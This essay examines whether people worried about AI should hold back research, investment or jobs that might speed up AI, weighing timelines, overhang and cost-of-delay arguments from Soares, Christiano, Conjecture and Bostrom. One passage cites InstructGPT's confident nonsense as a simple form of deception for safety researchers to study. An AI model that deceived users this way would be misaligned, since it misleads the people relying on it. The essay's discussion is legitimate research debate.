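# Should AI safety researchers avoid all work that might speed up AI?

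## Background: AI timelines and the practice of holding back work

Some people who fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI) hold back work because they think it might bring dangerous AI sooner. For example, a student who would enjoy machine learning might choose another subject, or a safety researcher might share an interesting finding with only a few colleagues. People who worry about AI disagree about this practice. Its defenders think nobody who expects a catastrophe should hasten it, while critics think such restraint has serious drawbacks and barely delays AI. They disagree about whether AI safety researchers should avoid all work that might speed up AI or only some of it, and if only some, how to decide which.

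### Timelines and the two kinds of research

"AI timelines" means how long it will take AI to reach a given level, here the level at which it could be catastrophic. Shortening or advancing timelines means bringing that date nearer. Nobody knows the date, so forecasters usually give probabilities, and their answers depend heavily on the level they have in mind. A common choice is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of current forecasts, points out that the yearly *State of AI Report* predicts AGI for 2027 without defining it. LEAP, a panel of experts and practised forecasters, defines AGI as AI that outdoes top experts at 90% of non-physical tasks and costs at most five times as much as a person. The panel's median date is 2050.

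Most of the texts in this debate date from 2022 and 2023, and AI has advanced a lot since. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months and found that nearly everybody had expected slower progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that unless somebody deliberately slows progress, AI will probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers. They start from an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic, a leading AI company, is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is doing part of the work.

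People who expect danger want AGI to arrive later because they think nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI pursue the goals its makers intend. In *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on this problem for many years, wrote that he expects literally everyone to die if AGI comes before its builders understand what they are doing. He also called it imperative to build AGI eventually, so he wants to delay it, not prevent it. More years would allow more research, and perhaps better laws and institutions.

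Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, while safety research is meant to make them less dangerous. Most of the safety research discussed here is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue intended goals. These definitions depend on the researcher's aim, and the results can differ from it. For example, someone who studies the inside of a model to check that it is safe (interpretability research) may well find out how to build a better one.

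### Three ways to slow AI down

The pseudonymous user 307th sorted ways of slowing AI down by whom they would affect in *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, an October 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place. Government enforcement, through regulation or bans, binds everyone, or at least a large group not selected for its concern about AI. Voluntary coordination, such as an agreement among OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to pause capabilities work, can reach only organisations that are already worried. Individual withdrawal is one person's decision not to do or publish some work for fear of shortening timelines.

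The post argues only against individual withdrawal, and 307th does not object to every attempt to slow AI. 307th thinks the distinction matters because campaigners blur it. In a comment elsewhere on the forum, 307th complains that they praise a worldwide, agreed stop and then use that praise to tell individuals to quit, although AI development would continue without those individuals. That seems right as far as it goes, since an argument for a treaty does not by itself show that anyone should resign. But individual withdrawal and voluntary coordination are harder to separate than the classification suggests. One reader replied that if many bright people decide against capabilities work, their decision changes what experts as a group believe. And anyone who publicly asks others to withdraw, as Soares did, is already trying to coordinate them.

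307th describes three increasingly broad forms of individual withdrawal: avoiding capabilities research, avoiding alignment research that might help capabilities, and avoiding anything connected to AI. The first has the most support. Even this is a large demand, because most people outside this community see capabilities research as simply AI research, and giving it up means giving up an ordinary career in the field.

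In his post, Soares, one of the most outspoken advocates of withdrawal from capabilities work, asked people who push the frontier of AI "directly and purposefully for its own sake" to stop. He told a reader that he was not asking people to avoid every action with some chance of advancing capabilities. He exempted alignment researchers who occasionally advance capabilities as a side effect they regret, though he thought some of them struck the balance badly.

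### MIRI's decision to keep its research private

Withdrawal can also extend to safety research, and 307th's first example is MIRI. In November 2018 the institute announced in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific gain for safety. The announcement has Soares's byline, though several colleagues helped write it.

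MIRI called its abstract research deconfusion, which meant getting clear enough about notions such as optimisation, or aiming a system at a goal, to think about them without talking nonsense. The link to faster AI is not obvious, so Soares explained the worry with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound to show how large the error can be, but it doesn't make computers faster. If a theory of alignment turned out to be like interval arithmetic, Soares thought MIRI should share it as widely as possible. Probability theory can't by itself pick out pictures of cats either, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares saw no good way to tell beforehand which of the two a theory of alignment would resemble, because the ideas that follow from an insight may take five or ten years to appear. He concluded that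 MIRI should be slow to release its work, potentially very slow.

MIRI adopted the policy partly for fear of helping capabilities, but it also expected the policy, overall, to make its own research considerably faster. Researchers tended to shy away from ideas they knew might be dangerous. At MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside, they reported that they could think more freely. Secrecy let them have an idea first and worry about publication afterwards. Writing up half-formed thoughts also took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders got much from them. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had turned them into equations.

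307th attributes the policy to "concern about short timelines and advancing capabilities", but MIRI treated these as separate considerations. Short timelines gave the institute a reason to hurry, and so to spend less effort on explaining itself. But they weakened the worry about leaks, since an abstract insight would have little time to find its way into AI systems before the dangerous ones arrived. Opinion inside MIRI was divided on how much time was left, and Soares did not want to commit to a course that was safe only if timelines were short. Holding back work for fear of leaks therefore makes most sense to people who think AGI is still some way off.

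MIRI expected that holding back its work would make it harder to recruit and assess new researchers and to raise money, and that it would get less scientific feedback from outside. Nearly five years later, Thomas Kwa wrote, "I think we were overly cautious with infosec" (information security), in the forum dialogue *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon (2023). He had worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, part-time after March, on a small team that Soares mentored.

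As Kwa reconstructs the danger, Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was good for both alignment and capabilities. If the team talked about its work to other alignment researchers, this way of thinking would spread among them and then to OpenAI, where it would speed up capabilities. Kwa thought the team had too little evidence to believe this.

Meanwhile the precautions got in the way of the work. The whole point of the project was for the team to absorb Soares's way of thinking, yet he kept most of his detailed ideas from them because those ideas were close to capabilities insights. The team needed his approval to share whatever he did tell them. Before sharing anything, the researchers would have needed a long conversation about which of their insights came from which of his, and this discouraged them from sharing at all. When they did talk to another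 researcher, late in the project, that researcher pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. Kwa would have preferred to work in the open until impressive results began to appear, and only then go private.

This is one person's verdict on one small team. Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team in May 2023, wrote in Bird Concept and colleagues' dialogue that the secrecy rules seemed "basically reasonable" to him. 307th quotes Kwa's remark but leaves out Gillen's. Kwa also argues partly that because the team was stuck, its secrets were probably not very dangerous, but nobody could have known that when the project began. His point about criticism that came too late is harder to dismiss, since lost feedback is one of the drawbacks MIRI had predicted in 2018. MIRI has since made a larger change, turning towards policy and outreach in its *MIRI 2024 mission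 and strategy update*.

### Withdrawal from anything connected to AI

The practice of holding back extends to people who do no AI research. 307th's main example is Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter that follows AI closely. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Mowshowitz (2023) told his readers not to invest in any AI company that might be short of funds, because the money would make it more ambitious and so accelerate AI. He made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which have practically unlimited cash whatever their share price. He also worried about products built on language models, though less than about work on the models themselves. Successful products attract more funding for the models, so he was more concerned about promising products. He was fairly relaxed about hype, since few people reach a large enough audience to make a difference. Soares seems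 to have minded hype more, and 307th cites a post in which he thanks DeepMind for apparently avoiding publicity for its achievements.

307th infers from these examples a belief that anything connected to AI "could conceivably advance timelines and therefore is inadvisable". Neither writer says that in the passages 307th quotes. Mowshowitz ranks activities by how much he thinks they accelerate AI, and he spends most of his article urging frightened readers to lead a normal life, including saving money and having children. He also recommends starting a business, but warns readers to think carefully if it involves AI. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, he said that worried people can work at an AI company if they have satisfied themselves that its safety work is genuine and will not end up as capabilities work. Steven Byrnes, who answered 307th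 at length, complained that the post overgeneralises about a community with many different opinions, and he seems right about this.

Still, people who share the worry have trouble telling which work it applies to. One job-seeker, replying to Soares's request, understood that a research job on OpenAI's next model was unacceptable, but was unsure about programming web pages for OpenAI, working at a hedge fund that invests in AI, or doing engineering at Google that had nothing to do with AI. To the job-seeker, too many things seemed connected to AI somehow. Someone answered that using existing AI to make products was fine but advancing the frontier was not, and added that programming web pages for a company at the frontier was also unacceptable.

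A commenter on 307th's post joked that any part of the global economy could conceivably have some link to AI, so people who worry about AI should quit their jobs, stop using any services and live as hermits. They might even have to learn to survive on sunlight, since the local ecosystem may affect the local economy. This hermitage objection is a joke, but it also makes an argument. Whether the argument works depends on what rule people like Soares and Mowshowitz actually hold, and on their reasons for holding it.

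## The argument for avoiding anything that might speed up AI

The joke about hermits mocks an argument that supporters of withdrawal rarely write out in full. It has three premises:

1. The earlier advanced AI arrives, the likelier it is to cause a catastrophe.
2. This act might make advanced AI arrive earlier.
3. People should not do what might make a catastrophe likelier.

If this argument is right, people should not do anything that might speed up AI, whether that is training a new model, publishing a safety paper or programming a web page for OpenAI. The argument depends on the claim that AI is more dangerous if it arrives earlier, which some people who fear AI reject. It also depends on what "might" means, and supporters and critics often seem to use the word differently.

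### Three meanings of "might"

Suppose a safety researcher has written a paper that has a 1% chance of bringing dangerous AI a week closer. (The numbers are invented.) Should the researcher publish it?

Under the possibility version of the rule, people should avoid any act that could conceivably shorten timelines. The researcher should therefore keep the paper private, because it has a one in a hundred chance of shortening them. The same would be true if the chance were one in a billion, however useful the paper was for safety.

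Under the expected-harm version, people should avoid acts whose expected harm from shortening timelines exceeds their expected benefit. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. The paper's expected speedup is a hundredth of a week, or about 100 minutes, so the researcher should publish if the paper would do more good than 100 extra minutes before dangerous AI arrives.

Under the purpose version, people should avoid acts meant to advance AI capabilities. An act "might" speed up AI roughly in the sense that it would do so if it achieved its aim. The researcher is trying to make AI safer, so this rule allows publication, even if the chance that it speeds up AI is much higher than one in a hundred.

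Almost any act might make AI arrive earlier, if "might" means only that it's possible, and it's hard to believe that people should avoid all such acts. A rule against acts that aim to speed up AI is much easier to accept, but it applies to far fewer people. The argument goes wrong when someone uses the weak meaning of "might" to bring an act under the rule and a stronger one to defend the rule. For example, a web page could conceivably help OpenAI, and nobody should gamble with everyone's lives, but these two claims don't show that anyone should stop making web pages.

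### What the advocates of withdrawal ask for

Soares asks for something close to the purpose version. Under *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, a reader asked him how to weigh a plan that would shorten timelines if it failed. If it worked, it would bring the world a tenth of the way to aligned AGI, and it also had a 20% chance of buying time by giving regulators clear evidence of danger. The reader expected Soares to recommend calculating the expected benefit and guarding against wishful thinking. Soares replied, without discussing the calculation, that he was making a basic point about pushing the frontier "by your own hands and for that direct purpose".

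But Soares made the request because he thinks such work contributes significantly, in expectation, to the destruction of everything he loves, so he seems to use purpose as a rough guide to harm. This makes some sense, since people who try to advance capabilities usually do it more effectively than people who do it by accident. But people can easily misdescribe their own aims. One reader complained that nobody who came across the post would recognise themselves in it, because they would all see faster AI as a regrettable side effect of their work. Someone replied that many people think faster AI is a benefit, and that they could find the post through a search engine. Another reader thought the exemption gave capabilities researchers a handy excuse, although the request would still have some effect. Soares had acknowledged that some people who just want to do capabilities research will find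 a way to call it alignment.

Soares's wording also leaves out people who deliberately advance capabilities as a means to safety. One commenter who works on capabilities at Anthropic wrote that this work reduces existential risk on balance, but put the chance that it was a horrible mistake at around 25%.

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) is about safety researchers whose work might speed up AI. Conjecture was an AI safety company that Connor Leahy founded and led. The post argues that anyone who thinks unaligned AGI has more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe should regard speeding up public progress towards it as "obviously bad". It accepts that doing so may sometimes be necessary, as most people accept that stealing sometimes is, but says that this requires much stronger evidence than usual. This is the expected-harm version of the argument,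 with a strong presumption against acceleration. Because the post objects to speeding up public progress, it leaves some room for research that stays private.

Leahy also puts the responsibility on the people who build AI. According to Buteau's *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, Leahy doesn't think competition excuses them, because they can choose to stop and governments can help with the wider coordination problem. Since 2026, he has worked on the government side of this problem as US executive director of ControlAI. None of this implies that people who use AI products or program at unrelated companies must stop.

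Mowshowitz applies the expected-harm version of the argument to one activity at a time. A reader asked him to rate how bad various activities were, from working at a major lab to chatting about the cool aspects of AI models. In his answer, which 307th quotes at length, he told the reader to estimate how much each activity accelerates AI and how much it improves our ability to align AI. He considered working on capabilities and directly funding that work both "maximally bad", and said which is worse depends on the scale. He worried less about applications and hype. He presented this as his personal view and told readers to consult their own model of the world.

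He is stricter about jobs than this might suggest. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he accepted real safety jobs at AI companies but strongly rejected building dangerous systems at OpenAI or DeepMind to gain career capital or improve the company's outlook on safety. He seems to judge jobs by their purpose, but his position also fits his estimates. He had warned in 2023 that people who go into AI to help end up, by default, working mainly on capabilities, so he probably expects their good intentions to have little effect.

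### Whether anyone holds the possibility version

The closest candidate is Leake (2024), *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, which calls basically all ideas about AI potentially "exfohazardous", meaning dangerous if they spread beyond the people who have them. Leake gives reasons to expect harm, not just to consider it possible. Building an aligned superintelligence is quite a bit harder than building just any superintelligence, and far more people, with far more resources, are trying to do the easier thing, so it is hard to know when publishing an idea will make things better. Leake applies the expected-harm version of the argument with very gloomy estimates, and only to publishing, not to economic life in general.

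A commenter on Conjecture's post who had joined OpenAI briefly made an argument closer to the possibility version, saying that unless people could be certain of several things, it was prudent not to draw extra capabilities out of existing models. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, took this to imply that people should never do anything with a bad effect, no matter how many good effects it has. Shah called that principle "extremely weird" and asked why someone who endorsed it would join OpenAI. The commenter withdrew the claim and said only that the harm from lost time is usually much larger than the benefit.

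Steven Byrnes, replying to 307th, wrote that everyone agrees on weighing pros and cons in important decisions, or at least that he hoped so. The advocates above bear him out, since none of them tells people to avoid every act that could conceivably shorten timelines. When pressed, writers who sound as if they do retreat to a claim about likely harm. Still, worried readers may hear the stricter rule even if nobody defends it. The job-seeker who asked Soares about non-AI engineering at Google had apparently heard something like it, and wondered whether this was taking things too far.

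### Whether earlier AI is more dangerous

All three versions assume that a catastrophe is more likely if advanced AI comes earlier. The usual reason is that safety research takes time. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares (2022) explains why extra researchers might not make up for lost years. Some research is serial, meaning each step has to wait for the one before. Suppose AGI is 26 years away and some part of alignment takes 25 years however many people work on it. Then a project that brings AGI two years closer is fatal, even if it completes a huge amount of other alignment work. Soares therefore rejects a common defence of mixed research, that it advances alignment more than it advances capabilities.

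In this model, losing a year at the beginning is as bad as losing a year at the end. Many people disagree, because they think safety researchers can do much more once they have something like the dangerous system to study. Kaj Sotala made this case in *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more* (2022). Sotala had given up AI strategy research after concluding that too much depended on what AGI would look like, which nobody knew, and thought that alignment researchers had a similar problem that capabilities research could help them with.

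One of Sotala's examples was InstructGPT, a language model OpenAI trained to follow instructions. When people asked it about something it knew nothing about, it produced confident nonsense. Safety researchers could study this as a simple form of deception, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix it. If deep learning, the technique behind such models, had arrived later and developed faster, researchers would have had less time for such work. Sotala also expected capabilities research to go more slowly now than it would later, with faster computers and a better understanding of the brain. Delaying it could therefore lead to a sudden spurt of progress, with too little time to apply what people learned to alignment.

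One reply compared having ten more years, with the kind of AI that will become dangerous available only in the last two, to having six years with that kind of AI available throughout. Ten years is the better choice for someone who thinks the essential work has to be done in sequence and can start before people see the system, but not for someone who thinks early work is mostly guesswork, who should choose six.

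But capabilities research doesn't necessarily provide those six years. As another reply pointed out, Sotala's argument works only if more research now makes AGI arrive more gradually. If it simply brings everything forward by some number of years, the effect is the same as if all the safety researchers had stopped work for that long and then resumed, which is plainly worse than having them work the whole time.

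### The overhang argument

People who think faster progress now can mean slower progress later usually talk about an overhang, which is capability that existing resources would already allow but nobody has developed yet, so it may arrive suddenly. The main defender of this view is Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This technique trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argued that holding RLHF back would have left an overhang. People would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed their mistake. He also argued that if spending on AI grows slowly now, it can grow faster later because it starts from a lower level.

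Conjecture answered that there is no clear difference between removing an overhang and discovering new capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step. According to the post, only a small circle around the game *AI Dungeon* knew about this for some years, and the delay slowed progress drastically. But Christiano thought the technique caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that researchers in the labs had already discussed it many times. He thought the delay had almost no effect on timelines.

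In the same reply, Christiano considered an advance that makes AI look as good today as it would otherwise have looked in a year. He thought it plausible that dangerous AI would then arrive half a year earlier. The shift could be less than a year because progress also depends on growing investment, better chips, newly trained people and companies that build products. Impressive AI speeds these up, but they still take time.

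The world has then lost a year with today's weaker systems and gained half a year with stronger ones. If a year now is worth 1 and a later year is worth *v*, the net effect is 0.5*v* − 1. The world loses the equivalent of half a year if all years are worth the same, breaks even if later years are worth twice as much, and benefits if they are worth more than that. If it gained only a quarter of a year, later years would have to be worth four times as much for it to break even.

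Christiano thought later years were worth more because he expected people to invest more in safety as the risks came closer, and research to become more useful as it dealt with more dangerous systems. He thought most of the safety community's current work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe. With *v* at 10, the formula gives a gain worth four years, which would be a strong argument for speeding AI up.

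Christiano did not draw that conclusion. His figure of ten applied to most safety work, and he said the average difference was smaller. He thought faster progress had been good until about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and bad afterwards. He reasoned that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, AI might have reached its 2023 level in 2018, but further scaling would have been slower and the world would have had longer to respond. By 2023 he believed faster progress was probably net negative, though less bad than people would guess if they ignored the overhang. So 307th's side can't use his estimate to justify speeding up AI in general. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he argued that publishing what AI agents can do lowers risk even if it attracts investment, but he strongly discouraged anyone from deliberately accelerating agents as a way to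 improve safety.

### How much time comes back, and what it is worth

The estimate contains two guesses, and critics attacked both. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, described unpublished work on whether an unusually large advance in a technology slows its later progress. If technologies follow an underlying trend that depends only on time, an early advance makes little difference to what comes later, and slower progress afterward restores most of the lost time. If advances happen at random and add up, an early one brings every later milestone nearer. In data on AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress, which fits the second possibility better. This counts against Christiano's estimate, but the researcher called the work very preliminary. The dataset was small and probably incomplete, and the team had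 done no rigorous statistics.

Conjecture suspected that small early gains could bring AGI much closer than they seemed to. It drew capabilities as an exponential curve and showed that a slight rise near the beginning made the first lethal AGI arrive much sooner. Shah answered that if capabilities on such a curve jump to where they would have been in a year, every later milestone arrives exactly one year earlier, and compounding doesn't increase that gap. Shah also noticed that the "slight" rise on the graph was equivalent to skipping between a third and a half of the time left before catastrophe. Conjecture said the graph was only an illustration. Shah seems right about the mathematics, but a pure exponential doesn't support Christiano's position either, since on that model none of the lost time is regained later.

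Conjecture agreed with Christiano that faster progress had become harmful, but dated the change slightly earlier, to GPT-2. It also had a better objection to the idea that the rest of the field would have made the same advances anyway. It thought AI had come to depend on ever larger general-purpose language models partly by accident, and that the field might have settled on something safer if GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not drawn so much attention to scale. If so, an advance can do harm by making one approach popular, and an estimate of how many months it sped up AI would not include that harm.

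The commenter from OpenAI described an ideal case for acceleration. In it, people know exactly how many years remain until AGI and have a button that instantly completes half of the remaining capabilities research. After they press it, research stops completely until the rest of the world would have caught up, then continues as if nothing had happened. Safety researchers get years to work with better systems and lose no time. But real advances don't come with such a stop. Other researchers learn from them, and investors see impressive demonstrations and spend more. If an overhang is the only remaining barrier to AGI, removing it is obviously bad.

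On the value of having more time later, Soares thought people had no workable plan for when they realise that dangerous capabilities have arrived. He expected them either to continue into disaster anyway or to slow down drastically and look for another approach. He would rather have put hard limits on the current kind of AI straight away. In a comment under Soares's request, Byrnes quoted his own essay and objected to plans that leave most of the safety work until the end, an objection Soares confirmed he shared. Byrnes also doubted that hurrying would make the end less rushed. He thought existing computers were already powerful enough for AGI, so that overhang would remain until somebody found the right method.

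Others measure the value of time differently. One critic of Soares focused on the time between understanding roughly how AGI will work and reaching strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of this period could be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the whole future. Someone replied that the period was probably negative, because people would build superintelligence before they understood it. Christiano's factor of two can't be much more than an example when people disagree about something this basic, but it does show that they would need to find out how much time would be regained and how well people would use it.

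### Whether "later" has arrived

The valuable years were still to come when Christiano wrote in early 2023, but some of them may now be here. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke openly of AGI having arrived. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, had already said in *The most important graph in AI right now* (2025) that models could do "meaningful work" on improving themselves. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outdo the best human research teams in 2027.

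If 2026 belongs to the valuable period, Christiano's estimate counts against speeding AI up. A year now would then be worth about as much as any remaining year, so *v* would be close to 1. Even if the world regained half of the lost time, it would lose the equivalent of half a year for every year of acceleration. It would probably regain less than half, because the estimate relied on slow processes such as training people and building products, and AI now does part of the research itself. Christiano wrote in 2023 that if catastrophically risky AI was very near, faster progress could be significantly net negative.

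The same reasoning is more favorable to people who sped AI up before 2023. Christiano thought it fairly likely that he would later decide that safety work in 2023 had mattered much less than work closer to the end, and so that faster progress in 2023 had been good after all. A researcher could therefore defend having helped with RLHF in 2019 and still refuse similar work today on the same principles.

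That defence works only if people use the late period well, and the evidence on this is mixed. Axios quotes one person who believes that Anthropic is trying its best but says "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that a researcher left Anthropic alarmed by what he had seen in three years there. Safety research could be going much better than in 2023 and still be too slow.

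People with longer timelines can't use this argument so easily. The median forecaster on the LEAP panel expects AGI in 2050. If that is right, the most valuable years could still be far away, and some acceleration now could in principle do more good than harm. People's forecasts therefore affect both how urgent they think safety work is and whether they think an early year is worth less than a late one.

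### The costs of delay

Even if earlier AI is more dangerous, waiting may not be worth it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He prefers to compare building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of a heart condition, rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison opponents of AI often make.

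Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average. If a launch succeeds, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

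which means when *x* is below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the promise of very long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the threshold would fall to about 33%.

People can also launch later, so Bostrom adds a model in which safety work gradually lowers the risk while people go on dying of other causes. With 40 years left on average, a person has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any one year. If a launch today has an 80% chance of success, waiting a year is worth it for that person only if it raises the chance to a little over 82%, because the person also has to survive the year. The best delay is longest when safety research lowers the risk slowly but steadily. If research is making no progress, waiting makes little sense, and if it is very fast, a long wait is unnecessary. For most of the settings Bostrom tries, the best delay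 is a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high. If people care less about the distant future, the best delay gets longer, since centuries of extra life then count for less.

These results concern only people who are alive now. Bostrom calls this a person-affecting perspective and contrasts it with an impersonal one, which also counts everyone who might live in the future. On the impersonal view, extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and Bostrom had found in 2003 that even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely. He had planned to analyse this perspective too, but left it out because the paper was already long. When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though he thought it might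 be part of a more plausible view.

Other critics were harsher. One wrote that the paper mainly justified a deal that kills 97% of humanity to extend the lives of the other 3%. Bostrom answered that the simple model was meant to show only that a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, not that such a risk was acceptable, and that his later models took more into account. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström classed the paper as accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

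Bostrom's timing model assumes that time makes AI safer, but he denies that this settles the matter. Under the expected-harm version, the deaths of people who die while waiting count against delay, and someone who holds that version has to say how much they count. Soares, who thinks building AGI eventually is imperative, could accept this and still want a long delay, because he expects a launch in present conditions to kill everyone. Even under Bostrom's simplest model, launching is the wrong choice when the risk is close to 100%. The purpose and possibility versions leave out the harms of delay, unless someone considers those harms when deciding whether to adopt the rule.

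For many settings, Bostrom recommends getting to AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Like Christiano, he thinks time is most useful near the end. But a researcher who speeds up progress to AGI can't count on anyone to arrange the pause, and Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

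## Estimating how much one person's work speeds up AI

Weighing the good an act does against the harm of speeding up AI requires some idea of how large the speed-up is. Few people in this debate offer a number. Christiano did in a 2023 comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, where he told Conjecture that a useful version of its post would need to "get quantitative".

### What to measure

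An act's effect on timelines is the date dangerous AI arrives if someone does the act, minus the date it arrives if they don't. If the answer is minus one week, the act speeds up AI by a week. Nobody knows either date, so people estimate an average over the possible outcomes, as with the hypothetical paper that had a 1% chance of speeding up AI by a week. The estimate also has to account for what other people would do. If a rival laboratory would have published the same idea a month later, publishing it now speeds up AI by a month at most, however important the idea is.

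New ideas are the easiest contribution to convert into time. For example, AlphaEvolve, an AI agent at Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1% (Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). On a common estimate, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, while the computing power used in training grows four- or fivefold (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Together these have the same effect as increasing computing power roughly 13-fold a year, which is a gain of 1% about every day and a half. So if every company had adopted AlphaEvolve's improvements, and nobody else would have found them, they would have brought later AI about a day and a half closer.

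Most people who work in AI contribute labour, not discoveries of that size. Others provide money for staff and chips, or help produce the chips. Publicity speeds up AI mostly by attracting money. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies pay for research largely with outside investment, so a demonstration that impresses investors can matter before it earns anything. Ordinary purchases and investments also provide money, usually in tiny amounts.

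### Christiano's estimate for safety research

Christiano's estimate concerns capabilities externalities, the gains in capability that arise as a side effect of safety work. It has three inputs:

- *A* is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He guessed 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety research.
- *B* is how much safety researchers advance capabilities if they ignore the side effects of their work, compared with how much they would advance them by trying. He guessed 10%.
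- *C* is how much worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. He guessed 10.

Suppose the safety researchers advance their own field by one month. If they had all worked on capabilities instead, they would have done a share *A* of the world's capabilities research in that month. As a side effect they do only a fraction *B* of that, so they bring capabilities forward by *A* × *B* months. Each of those months does *C* times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. The harm, as a fraction of the value of the safety work, is therefore

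*A* × *B* × *C*,

which comes to 1% if *A* is 1% and to 10% if *A* is 10%. The same fraction applies to an average individual. It may seem odd that a single researcher's side effects should matter less when there are few safety researchers, but each of them then does a larger part of the safety work.

Christiano chose 10 for *C* because he thought safety research was perhaps a tenth of all the useful preparation happening before dangerous AI arrives. He thought *C* had been much lower in the past and would rise as more of the world adapted to AI.

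He considered *B* the most important disagreement. Other people in the safety community seemed to put it nearer to 1, and when they talked about good alignment work they often seemed to mean something like 10. With *C* still at 10, the harm as a share of the value of the safety work is:

| *B* | If *A* is 1% | If *A* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Christiano) | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

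If Christiano's figure is right, side effects should matter little except in choosing between two equally good projects. He thought a figure of 1 would make them worth thinking about, and a figure of 10 would make them a major consideration in choosing a project. In the bottom row of the table, the harm from safety research at least equals its benefit.

A *B* of 10 would mean that safety researchers advance capabilities ten times as much by accident as they would on purpose. That sounds absurd, but people have a reason to believe it. One of Christiano's critics argued that some of the most valuable ideas in AI come from people who worry about safety, because they are unusually good at picturing AGI. Christiano replied that most of those ideas make no difference to progress, since the field has gained far more by spending money on larger models. He agreed that safety-minded people had probably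 sped up AI, but thought they had done so almost entirely on purpose, above all when OpenAI trained GPT-3, and deliberate speedups should not count as side effects.

Christiano seems more likely to be right about the average. But an average *B* of 0.1 could come from 99 harmless projects and one with a *B* of 10. A researcher who accepts his figure for the field could still have good reason to hold back a particular result.

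Christiano made two further corrections, both of which weaken the case for restraint. His simple model treats capabilities research as the only thing that shortens timelines, but he thought it contributed less than 30% of the total, with the rest coming from other processes such as better chips. This reduces the harm to less than 0.3–3% of the value of the safety work, and his own estimate was about 1%. Research plays a somewhat larger role in the growth figures above, where better algorithms account for about 40% of the combined growth and more computing power for the rest, but this hardly changes the result.

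Christiano also thought that restraint does more harm than it seems. If safety researchers avoid 30% of possible topics, they crowd into the remaining 70%, where they duplicate each other's work and run out of good problems. He guessed that this is at least two to four times worse than cutting all safety work by 30%. That is only a rough guide, because if a 30% cut in effort meant a 30% loss of value, four times that would be a loss of 120%.

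The model treats a month of safety progress as the same whoever produces it, which ignores Soares's point about serial research. It also assumes that safety research makes AI safer. Christiano suspected that many people who call a project harmful on balance really think it does nothing for safety, and he wanted them to say so, since such a project would be a waste even if it had no side effects. That seems right, but how much a project helps safety also affects whether it is harmful on balance. If it helps a tenth as much as its author believes, its side effects are ten times as large relative to its benefits as the author thinks.

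### One researcher's share

For people who work directly on capabilities, Christiano made a different guess. He thought that 10% more of them would speed up AI progress by about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and because progress also depends on computing power. Suppose the world has 30,000 capabilities researchers, a round number chosen for illustration. Then 10% more means 3,000 people, who in a year would bring AI forward by 3% of a year, or 11 days. A year has 525,600 minutes, so each of them is responsible for

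0.03 × 525,600 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 5 minutes.
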